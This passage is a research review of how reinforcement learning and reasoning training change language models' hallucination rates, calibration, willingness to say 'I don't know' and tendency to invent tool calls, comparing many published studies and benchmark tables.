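None of the four studies started from a model that had only been pretrained, so they can't show how much GRPO harms a better-calibrated model. Yaldiz and colleagues expect it to make a calibrated model overconfident too. They argue that if an answer token had a well-calibrated probability of 0.7, each reward for a right answer would push it higher. The three-answer example supports their argument, but they left the experiment for later work. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) comes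 closer to that experiment. It reports that GRPO worsened calibration in the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math, which lack the "Instruct" label of Alibaba's chat models. It attributes the damage to GRPO's advantages, which depend only on differences in reward within a group and so give the model no signal about calibration.

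## Reasoning models compared with non-reasoning and distilled ones

The GRPO experiments mostly measured confidence. Much of the research on whether reasoning models also state more falsehoods responds to a small table that OpenAI published in 2025.

### OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI's (2025) system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini compares them with an earlier reasoning model, o1, on SimpleQA and PersonQA, a set of questions about people. It reports each model's accuracy and "hallucination rate" on both tests. On PersonQA, o3's hallucination rate was 33%, about double o1's 16%, although o3 also got more questions right. The last two columns below are calculated from OpenAI's figures.

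| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

The table treats both rates as shares of all questions, although OpenAI describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If both rates covered only attempts, they would add up to 100%, but on PersonQA they add up to much less.

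OpenAI's explanation is that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more right ones and more wrong ones. The PersonQA results fit this. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, a net gain of 12 right and 17 wrong. So 59% of the extra answers were wrong, compared with 25% of o1's answers, as one would expect if o1 had mostly declined questions it was likely to get wrong. The error rate per attempt rose from 25% to 36%. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all the questions a model failed to get right, and by that measure it rose from 30% to 80%. The biggest change was that o3 declined much less often. These are net figures, so o3 may also have missed some questions that o1 answered correctly.

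OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse, because smaller models store less information about the world. The company was less sure about the difference between o1 and o3 and called for more research.

OpenAI trained all three models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, so the table doesn't compare reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. OpenAI also released no checkpoints from between the training stages. The figures show that one of these models guessed more than another, but not what caused the difference.

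### Figures for newer models

The 2025 rates no longer describe the best models. In an autumn 2026 ranking on Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 4 Carbon led with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a declined question counts as zero. Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of the questions, so it was wrong on about 22%, or roughly a quarter of those it attempted. A year earlier, GPT-5 was wrong on about 49% of the questions and more than half of those it attempted.

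Most of that improvement seems to come from knowing more. When Fable 5.1 didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer about 69% of the time, compared with 81% for GPT-5. A low rate is not very informative by itself, because a model can get one by declining to answer nearly every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a non-reasoning model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, in an earlier version of the ranking from Jackson and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra had the top index in that version, at 44.

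Developers' own reports are harder to compare. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model was right on 60.1% of a set of hard questions called 100Q-Hard and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong.

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings with very little reasoning. However, the sample consists of cases where earlier models failed, which favours any new model. If Sol was one of those earlier models, the comparison is biased against it. The section has no PersonQA or SimpleQA results and no measure of abstention.

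OpenAI's launch post for Astra also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark", with 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. The benchmark probably counts false claims about what the model can do, rather than factual errors in general. The post also describes a "capability-hallucination" test and says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two figures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items.

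### Opposite results on factual questions

To study the effects of training, researchers have to use open models whose related models are known. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* compares twelve reasoning models with counterparts that answer without long reasoning. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers. The last two columns give the counterpart's accuracy, then the reasoning model's.

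| Route | Reasoning model | Counterpart | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3, tuned | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| SFT, then RL | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | The same model, thinking off | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B, tuned | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
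| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| RL only | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Distilled | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| Distilled | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
| Distilled | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
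| Distilled | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| Distilled | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

The study concludes that SFT followed by reinforcement learning tends to reduce hallucination, while either one alone increases it.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models: DeepSeek-V3 with R1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, and four smaller Instruct models with distilled models of the same size. The reasoning models hallucinated much more on all three benchmarks.

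The two studies agree about distilled models but disagree about models trained with both SFT and reinforcement learning. Both studies tested V3 and R1, so a different choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

Part of the answer is that accuracy counts both refusals and false answers as failures. *Thinking Out Loud* reports how many questions each model left unattempted on SimpleQA and FreshQA, another factual test, so the two can be separated. The approximate figures in the table combine those counts with the reported accuracies, assuming FreshQA has 600 questions.

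| Model | Right | Not attempted | Wrong | Wrong, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 10% | 65% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 2% | 66% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10% | 23% | 67% | 87% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9% | 2% | 89% | 91% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 9% | 2% | 89% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9% | 51% | 40% | 82% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11% | 2% | 88% | 89% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 10% | 1% | 88% | 89% |

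R1 refuses fewer questions than V3, and the net result is more right answers and just as many false ones. Of the 32B models, the distilled one is slightly more accurate than the Instruct model but gives more than twice as many false answers. A study that measured only accuracy would record the distilled model as an improvement.

Li and Ng's benchmarks also differ in task. On TruthfulQA and HalluQA, models write answers and another model judges whether each is truthful. The judge was a fine-tuned GPT-3 for TruthfulQA and GPT-4 for HalluQA. TruthfulQA's rules count "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model that stops declining can score lower there even if its knowledge is unchanged. On HaluEval, the model picks the factually correct one of two candidate answers, so it doesn't have to recall the answer and can't score better by declining. Fewer refusals therefore can't explain why reasoning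 models did worse on HaluEval.

Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had got right and R1 wrong. Most of the errors came from a false step in R1's reasoning. Because they chose only questions that R1 got wrong, the sample shows how reasoning can cause errors but not how often it helps. A long chain of reasoning may help R1 retrieve an obscure fact for SimpleQA but lead it to reject the correct answer when it is shown two to choose from. That would reconcile the studies' results, though neither study tested it.

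### What distilled models are compared with

The size of the loss from distillation depends heavily on which model the distilled one is compared with. DeepSeek made its 14B and 32B distilled Qwen models from Qwen2.5 base models. Li and Ng compared them with the Instruct models, which Alibaba had trained from the same base models with different SFT data and preference tuning.

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unattempted, while the distilled model left only 76. The distilled model never went through the Instruct training, so it may never have learned to decline, rather than having lost its sense of what it doesn't know through training on reasoning. Kang and colleagues found that a model learns to decline only when its training examples pair "I don't know" with questions it can't answer, and DeepSeek chose its reasoning examples for their good answers. A count of refusals from the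 base model would show which explanation is right, but *Thinking Out Loud* doesn't include base models.

The distilled Qwen models lose much less when compared with their actual starting points. The 14B model falls by an average of 2.8 percentage points across SimpleQA and TriviaQA, and the 32B model by 1.7. R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the outlier, falling by 9.6 points.

Some of the other pairs are looser than they look:

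- DeepSeek's 7B and 1.5B distilled models started from Qwen2.5-Math, a version with extra mathematical pretraining. When Li and Ng compare them with the general Instruct models, the base model changes along with the later training.
- Llama 3.3 70B is itself an instruction-tuned model, although *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* labels it as a base.
- Qwen3-14B also had on-policy distillation, so it doesn't belong in a group defined by SFT alone.

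No study here used a teacher model trained without reinforcement learning, so the losses could come from imitating long chains of thought in general or from imitating patterns specific to R1's outputs.

### Reinforcement learning on its own

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* compares each of three RL-only models with the pretrained checkpoint it started from. This comparison is the cleanest test of reinforcement learning on a pretrained model. All three models lose accuracy on TriviaQA, and MiMo-7B loses two thirds of its correct answers.

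Not all of the lost answers became false ones. DeepMath-Zero sometimes repeats the same thought until it reaches its length limit, and a question with no final answer counts as wrong. Qwen3-32B, again acting as judge, found such loops in 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's failures on TriviaQA and final answers that contradicted the reasoning in another 4.3%. Together, these problems affected about 12 of every 100 questions. The model's accuracy fell by 20 points, so faults in carrying out the format could account for up to roughly 60% of the loss. The share would be smaller if the model would have missed some of those questions anyway.

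The small change in DeepMath-Zero's weights also suggests that the model hadn't forgotten facts on a large scale. On average, its weights moved about 1/290 as far as those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, which became more accurate. A small average change can still do damage if it falls in the wrong place, but the amount of change clearly doesn't predict the loss of accuracy. The study also uses a probe (a small classifier) to predict from a model's internal state whether it will answer correctly. Nine of the ten reported probe accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies, so the table probably contains the wrong numbers and can't support the claim that these models no longer represent uncertainty internally.

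DeepCoder was trained with reinforcement learning on code, starting from the 14B distilled Qwen model, and Skywork with reinforcement learning on mathematics, starting from the 32B one. Both distilled models had already been through SFT on reasoning. The reinforcement learning barely changed their factual results. SimpleQA accuracy went from 5.7% to 5.3% in the 14B model and from 7.3% to 6.8% in the 32B model, and both still attempt nearly every question.

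This weakens the idea that SFT followed by reinforcement learning makes a model more factual. DeepCoder and Skywork went through that sequence, and reinforcement learning restored neither their accuracy nor their refusals. The successful models in the first study differ from them in other ways. R1 is far larger and had a final round of general training, and the figures for Qwen3-32B come from a single set of weights with thinking on and off. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B has a pretrained model as its counterpart, and its gains are small, at 0.6 and 2.7 points. No public checkpoint from between SFT and reinforcement learning was tested for any of the four, so the gains can't be attributed to either stage in particular.

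### Calibration along each route

The answer for calibration also depends on the starting point, and on whether researchers read confidence from the model's words or its behaviour. *Thinking Out Loud* asked models to reason and then state a confidence. The table gives their expected calibration errors (ECEs) on competition mathematics (AIME) and the two factual tests.

| Size | Test | Instruct | Distilled | Distilled, then RL |
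|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | AIME | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.222 |
| 14B | SimpleQA | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.705 |
| 14B | FreshQA | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.514 |
| 32B | AIME | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| 32B | SimpleQA | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| 32B | FreshQA | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |

On mathematics, the distilled models are much better calibrated than the Instruct models, mainly because they solve far more problems. Both 32B models stated high confidence on the AIME problems, but the Instruct model solved about 10% of them and the distilled model 66%. Stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better in the distilled model, with an AUROC of 0.813 compared with 0.695 for the Instruct model. Skywork reached 0.928.

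On the factual tests, the distilled models are worse calibrated than the Instruct models. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the ECE covers only attempted questions, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined about half of all the questions, presumably including many it would have got wrong. Depending on how many of those refusals were on SimpleQA, its accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted could have been as high as 12.5%, compared with about 7% for the distilled model. That difference alone could explain up to five of the eight points by which the distilled model's ECE is higher.

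Comparing distilled models with those then trained by reinforcement learning avoids this problem, because both answer almost every question. After reinforcement learning, ECE fell on both factual tests at both sizes. Accuracy on SimpleQA also fell slightly, so the models must have stated lower confidence, by about 2 points in the 14B model and 8 in the 32B model. Ma and colleagues also found less overconfidence in stated percentages after GRPO, even as token probabilities rose. The reward in these runs doesn't directly encourage a high stated percentage, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. However, the lower stated confidence was hardly better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.613 to 0.632 at 14B and from 0.611 to 0.615 at 32B.

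DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than V3 on every test in *Thinking Out Loud*, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.324 on SimpleQA compared with 0.515 for V3. R1 wasn't trained directly from the tuned V3, so the two models differ in several training stages.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* instead measures confidence by sampling ten answers to each TriviaQA question. DeepMath-Zero's ECE was 0.156, compared with 0.114 for its base model. ECE also rose from 0.112 to 0.127 for the distilled R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, but improved from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B.

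Reinforcement learning was associated with worse calibration in DeepMath-Zero and better calibration in DeepCoder and Skywork. DeepMath-Zero started from a pretrained model with fairly well-calibrated answers and lost a third of its accuracy, while DeepCoder and Skywork started from distilled models that were already badly overconfident in what they stated. These results don't contradict each other, because both the starting points and the measures differed.

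### Invented tool calls

Models that act as agents can also make things up by calling a tool that doesn't exist. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, built a test from 296 tools and wrote a request for each that only that tool could fulfil, such as asking for the current time in a named town. In one version the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response is always to admit that the request can't be met, so the test measures willingness to decline and requires no factual knowledge.

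| Model | Condition | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Distilled from R1 | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruct | 62.5% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled from R1 | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
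| Qwen3-32B | Thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The distilled models have the sibling problem described earlier, and in the Qwen pair the base model differs too. The Qwen3 rows give a cleaner comparison because the only change is whether the model writes out its thoughts. Failures rise in all four comparisons, but only one rise is large. With an irrelevant tool, Qwen3-8B went from 107 failures to 168 out of 296, which is unlikely to be chance. With no tools it went from 12 to 16, which could easily be chance. For Qwen3-32B, turning on thinking also raised TriviaQA accuracy by 4 points in the earlier study, so thinking can help a model recall facts and perhaps make it slightly more likely to invent a tool.

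Yin and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning themselves, so they could compare the same model before and after training. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tasks that require tools, its failure rate with no tool available rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. Training the same model on GSM8K mathematics problems, without tools, also raised failures on both versions of the test. The effect therefore isn't limited to models trained to call tools.

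This damage was fairly specific. The tool training made the model much worse at recognizing when it had no tools, but its score for following instructions fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 on one benchmark and from 60.8 to 59.4 on another. Its score on an independent test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

Yin and colleagues repeated the tool training without the thinking step, keeping the data, reward and settings the same, to separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of reasoning.

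| Training | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL, calling tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL, thinking first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

They conclude that the increase in invented tools is associated with the reasoning step more than with reinforcement learning in general. The experiment is well designed for that question, but the two runs didn't learn equally well. The reward rose by 0.23 in the run with thinking and by only 0.06 in the run without it. The model that called tools directly may have invented fewer of them because it had learned less of the behavior that the reward encouraged. It would be fairer to compare the two runs at the same reward, for example by using an early checkpoint from the run with thinking.

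## How rewarding correct answers can produce more false ones

Yin and colleagues found that GRPO on mathematics problems makes a model invent tools, even though an automatic check never rewards a false answer. The reward may train the model to guess at questions it would once have declined to answer. It may also reinforce false statements in a chain of thought whenever the final answer happens to be right.

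### Why "I don't know" never pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes the incentive to guess to how tests are scored. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit.

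The paper proposes telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A model that is right with probability $p$ then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The average score from answering is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 (the paper misprints it as 2). A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2.

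The paper's argument is about benchmarks, which affect training indirectly because developers want high scores. RLVR uses the same scoring rule to update the model's weights directly. Suppose a model trained with GRPO samples eight answers to a question, of which one is right, five are wrong and two are "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven each get −0.38, which means training discourages saying "I don't know" as much as giving a wrong answer.

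This favours guessing over abstaining. The six attempts to answer have an average advantage of +0.13, while the two abstentions have −0.38, so training makes the model more likely to attempt an answer. The model also learns which answer to this question is right, but it may carry only the habit of answering over to new questions.

Suppose the model's attempts are right one time in six on new questions too, and that it used to decline 25 of every 100 questions. It then gave about 12 right answers and 63 wrong ones. When it attempts all 100, it gives about 17 right answers and 83 wrong ones, so accuracy rises by about 4 points and false answers increase by about 21.

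If wrong answers carried a penalty of 3, each abstention in the same eight samples would have an advantage of +1.07 and each wrong answer would have −0.76, so training would encourage the model to abstain.

GRPO creates this pressure only when at least one sample is correct. If all eight samples are wrong answers or abstentions, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage. A question with no correct answer therefore doesn't train the model to answer or to abstain. If a model stops declining unanswerable questions after this kind of training, that behavior must have generalized from answerable ones.

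### Refusals after training on mathematics

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested for this effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which they call base models, and in two tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition problems using PPO. PPO estimates advantages differently from GRPO, but the researchers again gave an abstention the same reward as an error. In every prompt, they told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, and they counted only that exact reply as a refusal.

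After training, every model refused fewer unanswerable questions on all three test sets. On UMWP, a set of flawed arithmetic word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. Even before training, no model refused more than about 20% of the questions on average across the three sets.

The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. They had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, remove a necessary detail or make it vague. For example, a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers". Only a refusal earned the reward on these problems, and the reward for the answerable problems stayed the same. The table compares refusal rates after ordinary training and after the mixed training. The last column is calculated from the paper's results.

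| Model | UMWP | SelfAware (factual questions) | Altered competition problems | Average accuracy on five answerable tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

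Three of the four models learned to refuse most unanswerable questions while losing 2 to 4 points of accuracy. Whether reinforcement learning destroys abstention therefore depends on what it rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems, perhaps because it refused math problems so rarely that training had almost no refusals to reward. Larger shares can reduce accuracy more. When half the problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

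The SelfAware results may overstate the improvement. That set contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens live, and every answerable test was mathematical. A model that refused every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware without losing points on the other tests. The mixed training still gave no reward for declining a sound problem that the model couldn't solve. It taught models to notice faulty questions, which is different from admitting that they don't know a fact. In a sample that Shi and colleagues checked by hand, about 13% of o3-mini's alterations failed, so some of the rewarded refusals were probably mistakes.

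### Abstention across training stages

*AbstentionBench* covers a much wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, for example because the answer is unknown or the question rests on a false premise. It also counts more kinds of reply as abstention, including asking for a missing detail or pointing out the false premise. A language model classified the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstains on 66% of the questions, far more often than it gave the exact refusal that Shi and colleagues required.

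The table shows how accuracy and abstention changed at each training step. Abstention is the share of unanswerable questions the model declined to answer, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Training step | Accuracy | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT | 42% → 65% | 44% → 43% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 65% → 74% | 43% → 53% |
| Tülu 3 8B | RLVR | 74% → 75% | 53% → 51% |
| Tülu 3 70B | SFT | 50% → 70% | 49% → 57% |
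| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | 70% → 79% | 57% → 67% |
| Tülu 3 70B | RLVR | 79% → 79% | 67% → 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Distillation from R1 | 78% → 81% | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning on reasoning (s1.1) | 75% → 80% | 71% → 43% |

RLVR lowered abstention by only one or two points in Tülu 3. The gains at the earlier stages may partly reflect practice on similar questions, because Tülu 3's training data included examples from the CoCoNot dataset, which also supplied some of the test questions.

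The two large losses average 24 points, the figure in the paper's abstract. Both models learned to reason by imitating written solutions rather than through reinforcement learning, so no reward for correct answers acted on them directly. They started from the Instruct models they are compared with, which could decline to answer, and largely stopped declining after this training. The distilled Qwen models in *Thinking Out Loud*, by contrast, may never have learned to decline. R1's own reinforcement learning may still be an indirect cause of the two losses.

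OpenAI's o1 had large-scale reinforcement learning but still abstained on 66% of the questions, as often as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an ordinary chat model. OpenAI may have trained o1 to abstain by other means, so this doesn't show that the reward was harmless.

The test procedure may exaggerate the loss in s1.1. The researchers stopped its reasoning after 4,000 tokens and inserted "Final Answer:", which prompts an answer more than a question or a caveat.

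#### Recognising a faulty question and answering anyway

Reasoning models often seem to detect that a question can't be answered. *AbstentionBench* found more expressions of uncertainty when the judge read the chain of thought as well as the final reply, though this also caused more false alarms on answerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to express this. We would expect these results if training had changed how readily the models decline to answer but not their ability to detect unanswerable questions.

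*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions from six model families on 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, whose unanswerable questions are school mathematics problems with one quantity removed. A prompt warned the reasoning models that information might be missing. When it was, they identified the gap within about the first quarter of their reasoning but often went on to answer anyway.

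The reasoning models did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, while in four of the six pairs the instruction-tuned model did better on the unanswerable ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning caused this gap. But the gap would also widen if reasoning training only made models better at answerable questions. Some pairs also differ in more than reasoning training. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B is paired with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the two were trained separately from the same base model.

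They then trained four reasoning models using a GRPO reward that penalised reasoning after it was clear whether information was missing. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average and reasoning chains became 44% shorter. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so the models had many more chances to earn a reward by abstaining than in ordinary RLVR.

Reasoning itself may cause some of the loss, whatever the model's training. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on robot instructions it should have declined, such as ones that refer to a missing object. The model abstained less often at higher reasoning settings. The paper suggests that longer deliberation helps a model find a plausible plan or workaround. In *AbstentionBench*, giving s1.1 more tokens for reasoning made it abstain less on UMWP, a set of incomplete mathematics problems, but made no clear difference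 on another such set. Results for o1 were mixed.

### False statements in rewarded reasoning

GRPO calculates the reward from the final answer but applies the resulting advantage to every token of the response. For example, a reasoning chain might contain the false claim that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then a correction, and finally the correct answer to a question about the highest mountain. Training then makes the whole chain more likely, including the false claim.

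Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether models learn such statements. They trained Olmo 3 7B Think, four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and OLMoE-1B-7B, a small model from the Allen Institute. They ran GRPO on 3,609 questions from TriviaQA and the same number from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories. For TriviaQA they started from the finished models, while for QuALITY they took base models, trained them on the stories and then gave them SFT before GRPO.

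The models made eight attempts at each question. Where some attempts were right and others wrong, the researchers picked a right one and had GPT-4.1-mini find a false statement $h$ in its reasoning. They turned the statement into a multiple-choice question with three other options and put it to checkpoints saved during training. The memorisation score is

$$m(h) = \text{average recall of } h \text{ after the update} - \text{recall of } h \text{ just before it}$$

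Recall at a checkpoint is 1 if the model picks the false statement and 0 otherwise. For comparison, the researchers also collected false statements from questions the models never trained on and wrong attempts at the training questions. In a separate test, they replaced one option with "None of the above". The table gives averages over the six models in percentage points, some calculated from the paper's results for each model.

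| Source of the false statement | Choosing it, QuALITY | Choosing it, TriviaQA | "None of the above", QuALITY | "None of the above", TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right attempts | +5.7 | +4.0 | −8.2 | −6.3 |
| Questions outside training | +0.5 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −1.2 |
| Wrong attempts | −0.2 | −2.0 | +10.4 | +5.5 |

Across both datasets, recall of rewarded false statements rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 points for statements from questions not used in training. The models also became 7.23 points less likely to reject a rewarded false statement by choosing "None of the above". The effect appeared in every model on both datasets and was about as strong with PPO. A small KL penalty reduced it by only half a point on QuALITY.

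Retracting a statement did not keep models from learning it. On TriviaQA, the memorisation scores for retracted and unretracted statements differed by at most 0.18 points in any model. Labelling errors could hide a small difference, since a manual check found the labels correct for 87% of retracted statements and 91% of unretracted ones. But if retraction prevented learning, a gap should still have been visible.

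False statements from harder questions generally had higher scores, as expected from the GRPO formula. When only one of eight attempts is correct, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.38 for each correct attempt when seven are correct. A false statement in the only correct attempt is therefore reinforced seven times as strongly.

#### From multiple choice to free answers

The main limitation is that these scores come from multiple-choice questions. A model that picks a false statement from four options may never write it in a free answer, and Atmakuru and Goyal don't treat the scores as rates of free-form hallucination. They also measured how likely the model was to generate the false statement in response to the original question. After the update, this probability rose sharply for rewarded statements, with no comparable rise for statements outside training. This measure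 is closer to free writing, but it doesn't show how many more falsehoods a user would see.

Training mostly strengthened errors the models were already inclined to make. Before the relevant update, they already picked the false statement about 40% of the time on TriviaQA, and afterwards about 44%. On QuALITY, the share rose from 74% to 79%.

In a small hand-checked sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, 39 happened to have the true answer among the options. On those 39, the number of times a model chose the true answer fell from 27 to 15 by the end of the first pass, while the number of times it chose the false statement rose from 8 to 14.

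### How much each mechanism could explain

When a model starts answering questions it used to decline, it can add at most one false answer for each of them. On PersonQA, o3 declined so many fewer questions than o1 that a greater readiness to guess could account for its whole increase in wrong answers. Guessing more often can explain very little of an increase in a model that already attempted nearly every question.

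Guessing more often also can't explain a fall in accuracy, because it should produce a few more right answers. DeepMath-Zero must therefore have lost accuracy on TriviaQA for another reason, such as its repetitive loops.

The amount of abstention that the reward removes varies widely. Shi and colleagues found that ordinary training cut one model's refusals by about three quarters, while the RLVR stage of Tülu 3 lowered a broader measure by only one or two points. Shi and colleagues trained only on mathematics, whereas Tülu 3's reward also covered following instructions, which may have preserved other kinds of reply. Part of the difference could also come from Shi and colleagues' stricter definition of refusal, under which a model that asked for the missing number would have counted as answering.

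Learned false statements probably explain much less of the hallucination measured on public benchmarks. The effect is specific to statements the model wrote and was rewarded for. Recall of false statements about other questions rose by only 0.17 points, so the effect should hardly show up in results on a test of new questions.

GRPO also discourages many false statements. The advantages in each group sum to zero, so a statement that appears equally often in right and wrong attempts gets roughly no net reinforcement. The models became better at rejecting statements from wrong attempts. The accuracy of their final answers to new TriviaQA questions rose by an average of 3.2 points over two passes through the data, even as they learned false side details.

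The risk of learning false facts this way also depends on the training task. Atmakuru and Goyal rewarded correct answers to factual questions, and GPT-4.1-mini judged that between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the successful reasoning chains contained a false statement. Reasoning about an equation involves few claims about people or places, so reinforcement learning on mathematics gives a model much less opportunity to learn false facts. When GRPO on GSM8K made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invent more tools, the more likely cause was therefore that the model had become less ready to decline. Memorised falsehoods could matter more in models trained on many factual questions, especially hard ones, where a lucky correct answer is reinforced most strongly.

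## Testing an explanation by changing the training objective

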